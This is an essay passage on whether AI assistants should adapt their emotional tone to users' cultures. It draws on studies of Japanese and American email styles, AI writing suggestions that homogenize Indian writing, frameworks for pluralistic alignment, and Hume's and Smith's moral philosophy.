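The first reason for a model to fit its users' emotional norms is politeness. These norms guide how people apologize, complain and console, and someone who breaks them can seem rude without meaning to. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 175 full-time employees in Japan and the United States wrote to a boss in their own language, for example to refuse a task. Without AI, the Japanese participants wrote in a more indirect and apologetic style than the Americans. A draft that suits an American office could therefore make a Japanese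 employee look disrespectful. The study didn't test how bosses would react, so this risk is an inference from earlier work.

Models already adapt to some extent. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote much more indirect and apologetic drafts when prompted in Japanese.

There is less evidence about what users want. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Afterward, 76.2 percent said they would prefer a more humanlike AI. In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the researchers separately varied the chatbot's presentation (a human name, emojis, informal language) and its warmth. People sent more messages to the version that was both informal and warm than to the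 one that was neither, but they did not entrust it with more points in a game with real rewards.

The effects seemed to differ by country. Brazilians responded well to humanlike design. Japanese participants who got the informal version without added warmth trusted it less and were less inclined to use it again. The researchers describe this as a backlash against humanlike design, but it could equally be a reaction to a chatbot that was informal but not warm. It doesn't show that Japanese users want a colder assistant. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory.

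How much empathy people want from a model may depend as much on the task as on their country. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), most participants wanted little or no empathy when they were trying to finish a task efficiently, and more when the subject was personal. If so, a tone chosen by nationality would not suit the same person in every conversation.

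A more serious problem is that a user may not feel the way most people in their community do. In the CuLEmo test, the majority answer in India to a marriage arranged without one's input was neutral. A model that followed this norm would give an Indian woman who is furious about such a marriage a reply suited to people who don't mind, stereotyping her and, in effect, siding with her parents.

Faithful mirroring would also reproduce anger and contempt. Models' tweets about mask mandates contained less anger and disgust than people's, so a closer match would require more of both. A defender of mirroring can reply that an assistant should match the way people talk to someone who has asked for help, which is usually gentler than the way they post. That is a good reason to choose the reference population carefully. But people can also speak contemptuously of a religious minority when they talk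 with friends, so the defender needs some limit on which norms a model should mirror, and that limit can't come from the community's own norms.

Constant calm is still not a good default. A student who felt angry after being assaulted on a bus needs a reply that recognizes the anger. A model can do that, and agree that the anger makes sense, without writing angrily.

### One character in every language

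The argument for keeping a single character across languages is equal treatment. If a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker show an assistant the same flawed business plan, both should learn that it is flawed. The developer can also check the assistant against one standard instead of a separate one for each language.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes fairly close to this position, because it describes core values such as warmth and honesty without specifying how they should vary by language. But the company doesn't conclude that Claude should sound the same everywhere. It has measured differences in how Claude responds across languages, and says it isn't sure how much of this variation is desirable and doesn't know what kinds users want. It says it would have to understand and weigh the perspectives of each language's speakers to decide.

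A single character may also reflect one culture more than others. Pourdavood found Claude's positions closest to those of northern European and English-speaking countries. He argues that if the people who write a constitution share the culture that already dominates the training text, training on the constitution may entrench that culture's values. He recommends involving people from around the world in writing it. This would make the document more representative, but the writers might agree only on wording too vague to settle the questions that divide them.

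A model's style can also spread to its users' writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write in English about a favorite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

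The researchers also trained a classifier to identify a writer's country. Its accuracy was 90.6 percent on texts written without AI and 83.5 percent on texts written with it. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. The email result is more informative because the emails didn't mention local dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's country.

GPT-4o's suggestions moved Indians' writing toward Americans' natural style more than they moved Americans' writing toward Indians', though both effects were small. They also made the texts within each group more alike, so some of the change is probably movement toward the model's own style, which may be closer to how Americans write.

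The study measured style rather than emotion, but two essays about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, show how the two can overlap. A participant writing alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another, writing with suggestions, called the festival a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

Agarwal and colleagues also argue that the AI served Indians less well, because each suggestion they accepted sped up their writing less. But Indians accepted more suggestions, and the total time saved was similar, 35 percent for Indians and 30 percent for Americans. The evidence that the AI changed Indians' writing is stronger than the evidence that it helped them less.

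In the email experiment by Sakai and colleagues, each participant first wrote an email alone, then wrote one with a complete draft in a direct style and one with a complete draft in an indirect, apologetic style. The researchers scored each email by counting signs of indirectness and apology per 100 words. The direct draft lowered the Japanese participants' score by 3.70, and the apologetic draft raised the Americans' score by 4.90. Drafts in the style of the participant's own culture changed the score by about half a point or less.

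The researchers conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. A simpler reading is that people mostly sent what the model wrote. On average, 87 to 95 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the draft least like the writer's own style changed the email most. Everyday effects are probably smaller, because the researchers chose the most contrasting drafts they could and analyzed only people who had used both drafts. That excluded 36 percent of the Americans, one of whom explained that writing from real feeling was "more genuine". Still, the influence worked in both directions, so an assistant with Japanese manners would create the same problem for Americans.

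Neither experiment tested whether people kept the new style when they later wrote alone. There is some evidence of effects beyond the text. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Hohenstein and colleagues in which AI-suggested replies changed the emotional tone of conversations and how the participants saw each other. In another study, by Jakesch and colleagues, writing with a model that favored one side of a debate changed the attitudes people reported afterward.

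### Showing the range and letting the user choose

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to reflect human diversity. To see how they differ, imagine that a man whose mother is moving into a care home asks an assistant how he should feel. Suppose also that, of the people in his country who have been through this, 60 percent mainly felt guilt, 30 percent relief, and 10 percent anger at relatives who hadn't helped.

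Under Overton pluralism, the model gives all the reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it without settling the matter, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. The reply would describe guilt, relief and anger, and explain why people feel each. Developers can add further limits, such as for safety. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a plain list can make a rare reaction look as common as a typical one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, so the reply could mention that guilt is the most common feeling.

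Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from a particular perspective. If the man asks how someone who believes in caring for parents at home would see it, the reply would focus on guilt and duty. Steering with a broad label, such as a nationality, can produce a stereotype instead, and developers have to decide which perspectives the model should refuse to adopt. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies both cultural alignment and personalization as steerable pluralism. Fitting a community and following a user's choice therefore require the same ability, and the dispute is over who picks the perspective.

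Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as the population would. If 1,000 people in the man's position asked, about 600 would get a reply about guilt, 300 about relief and 100 about anger. A simulated survey needs this, and the affective alignment score measures something close to it. But each person would receive one reaction picked by chance, which is an odd way to help someone. The model would also repeat harmful views in proportion to their popularity, and it is unclear which population a general chatbot should match.

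Current training seems to reduce this last kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' and people's answers to international opinion questions, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance from Japanese answers was 0.33 for the base version of Google's Gemma 7B and 0.51 for the version with further training. This may not matter much for an assistant that can still describe the range of views accurately.

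Any description of the range of views also depends on whose views it covers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends stating both how a model should respond to disagreement and whose judgments define success. For example, a reply that covered every common American reaction to care homes could still omit the usual Korean one.

A model that offers a range of answers and follows the user's stated preference doesn't have to guess what someone feels from the language they write in. But someone in distress may not want a survey of possible reactions, and in the study of empathy and privacy, people who wanted validation didn't necessarily want more in-depth input. Many users will probably never state a preference, so developers still need a default tone and must choose between fitting it to the user and keeping it consistent.

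Choice may be valuable in itself. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that AI's advantage over human partners in short supportive conversations came mainly from people who had preferred AI from the start. A model rated the AI's replies as about equally empathetic whether or not people had got the partner they chose. But people chose between a human and an AI, so the result only indirectly supports letting them choose a tone.

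### Whether a community's feelings settle what is right

When a user asks whether an act is wrong, the model's answer is more than a matter of politeness. David Hume and Adam Smith both base moral judgment on feeling, but this doesn't commit them to mirroring, because neither thinks that adding up people's feelings settles a moral question.

In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume observes that we sympathize more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with our countrymen than with foreigners. Yet we admire a good quality just as much in someone from China as in someone from England. He explains that people could never discuss anyone's character if each judged only from their own position, so they adopt "steady and general points of view". A diligent servant may inspire more affection in us than Marcus Brutus, whom we know only from history, but we don't call the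 servant more praiseworthy, because we know we would admire Brutus more if we were equally close to him. Hume adds that when our feelings don't change, we at least correct our language.

Smith judges feelings by what a well-informed and impartial spectator would feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that this may differ from what people in a society actually feel, since real spectators are often ignorant or have something to gain. Hume thought feelings pass between people like vibrations between strings, whereas Smith thought we imagine ourselves in the other person's situation, so what we feel may not match what they feel. The sufferer then restrains the feeling, and the onlooker tries to share more of it. By this standard, a good reply to a furious user would take the anger as seriously as the situation warrants, without being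 furious or cheerful itself.

Smith allowed for some cultural variation. He thought the French valued politeness more than the Russians did, and the Dutch valued frugality more than the Poles did. He considered these differences of emphasis harmless and thought they could not change the essentials of how people behave. A more apologetic email in Japanese would be a difference of this kind. But a model would go beyond a difference of emphasis if it told the woman with the arranged marriage that she has no reason to be angry, since most people in her country would feel neutral.

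A relativist could disagree, arguing that a community's sentiments determine what is right for that community and that no impartial standpoint exists from which to correct them. This view guards against the danger of mistaking one culture's sentiments for impartial ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith's impartial spectator begins as a product of society, so an American developer who tries to imagine one may well give it American sentiments.

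But the relativist has to say which community counts. The woman belongs to a country, a religion, a generation and a family, and these may disagree. If the majority's feelings settle the matter, anyone who objects to them, including every reformer, is wrong by definition. The relativist can answer that the community's considered norms count, rather than whatever most people feel, but then a survey of feelings doesn't settle the question for the relativist either.
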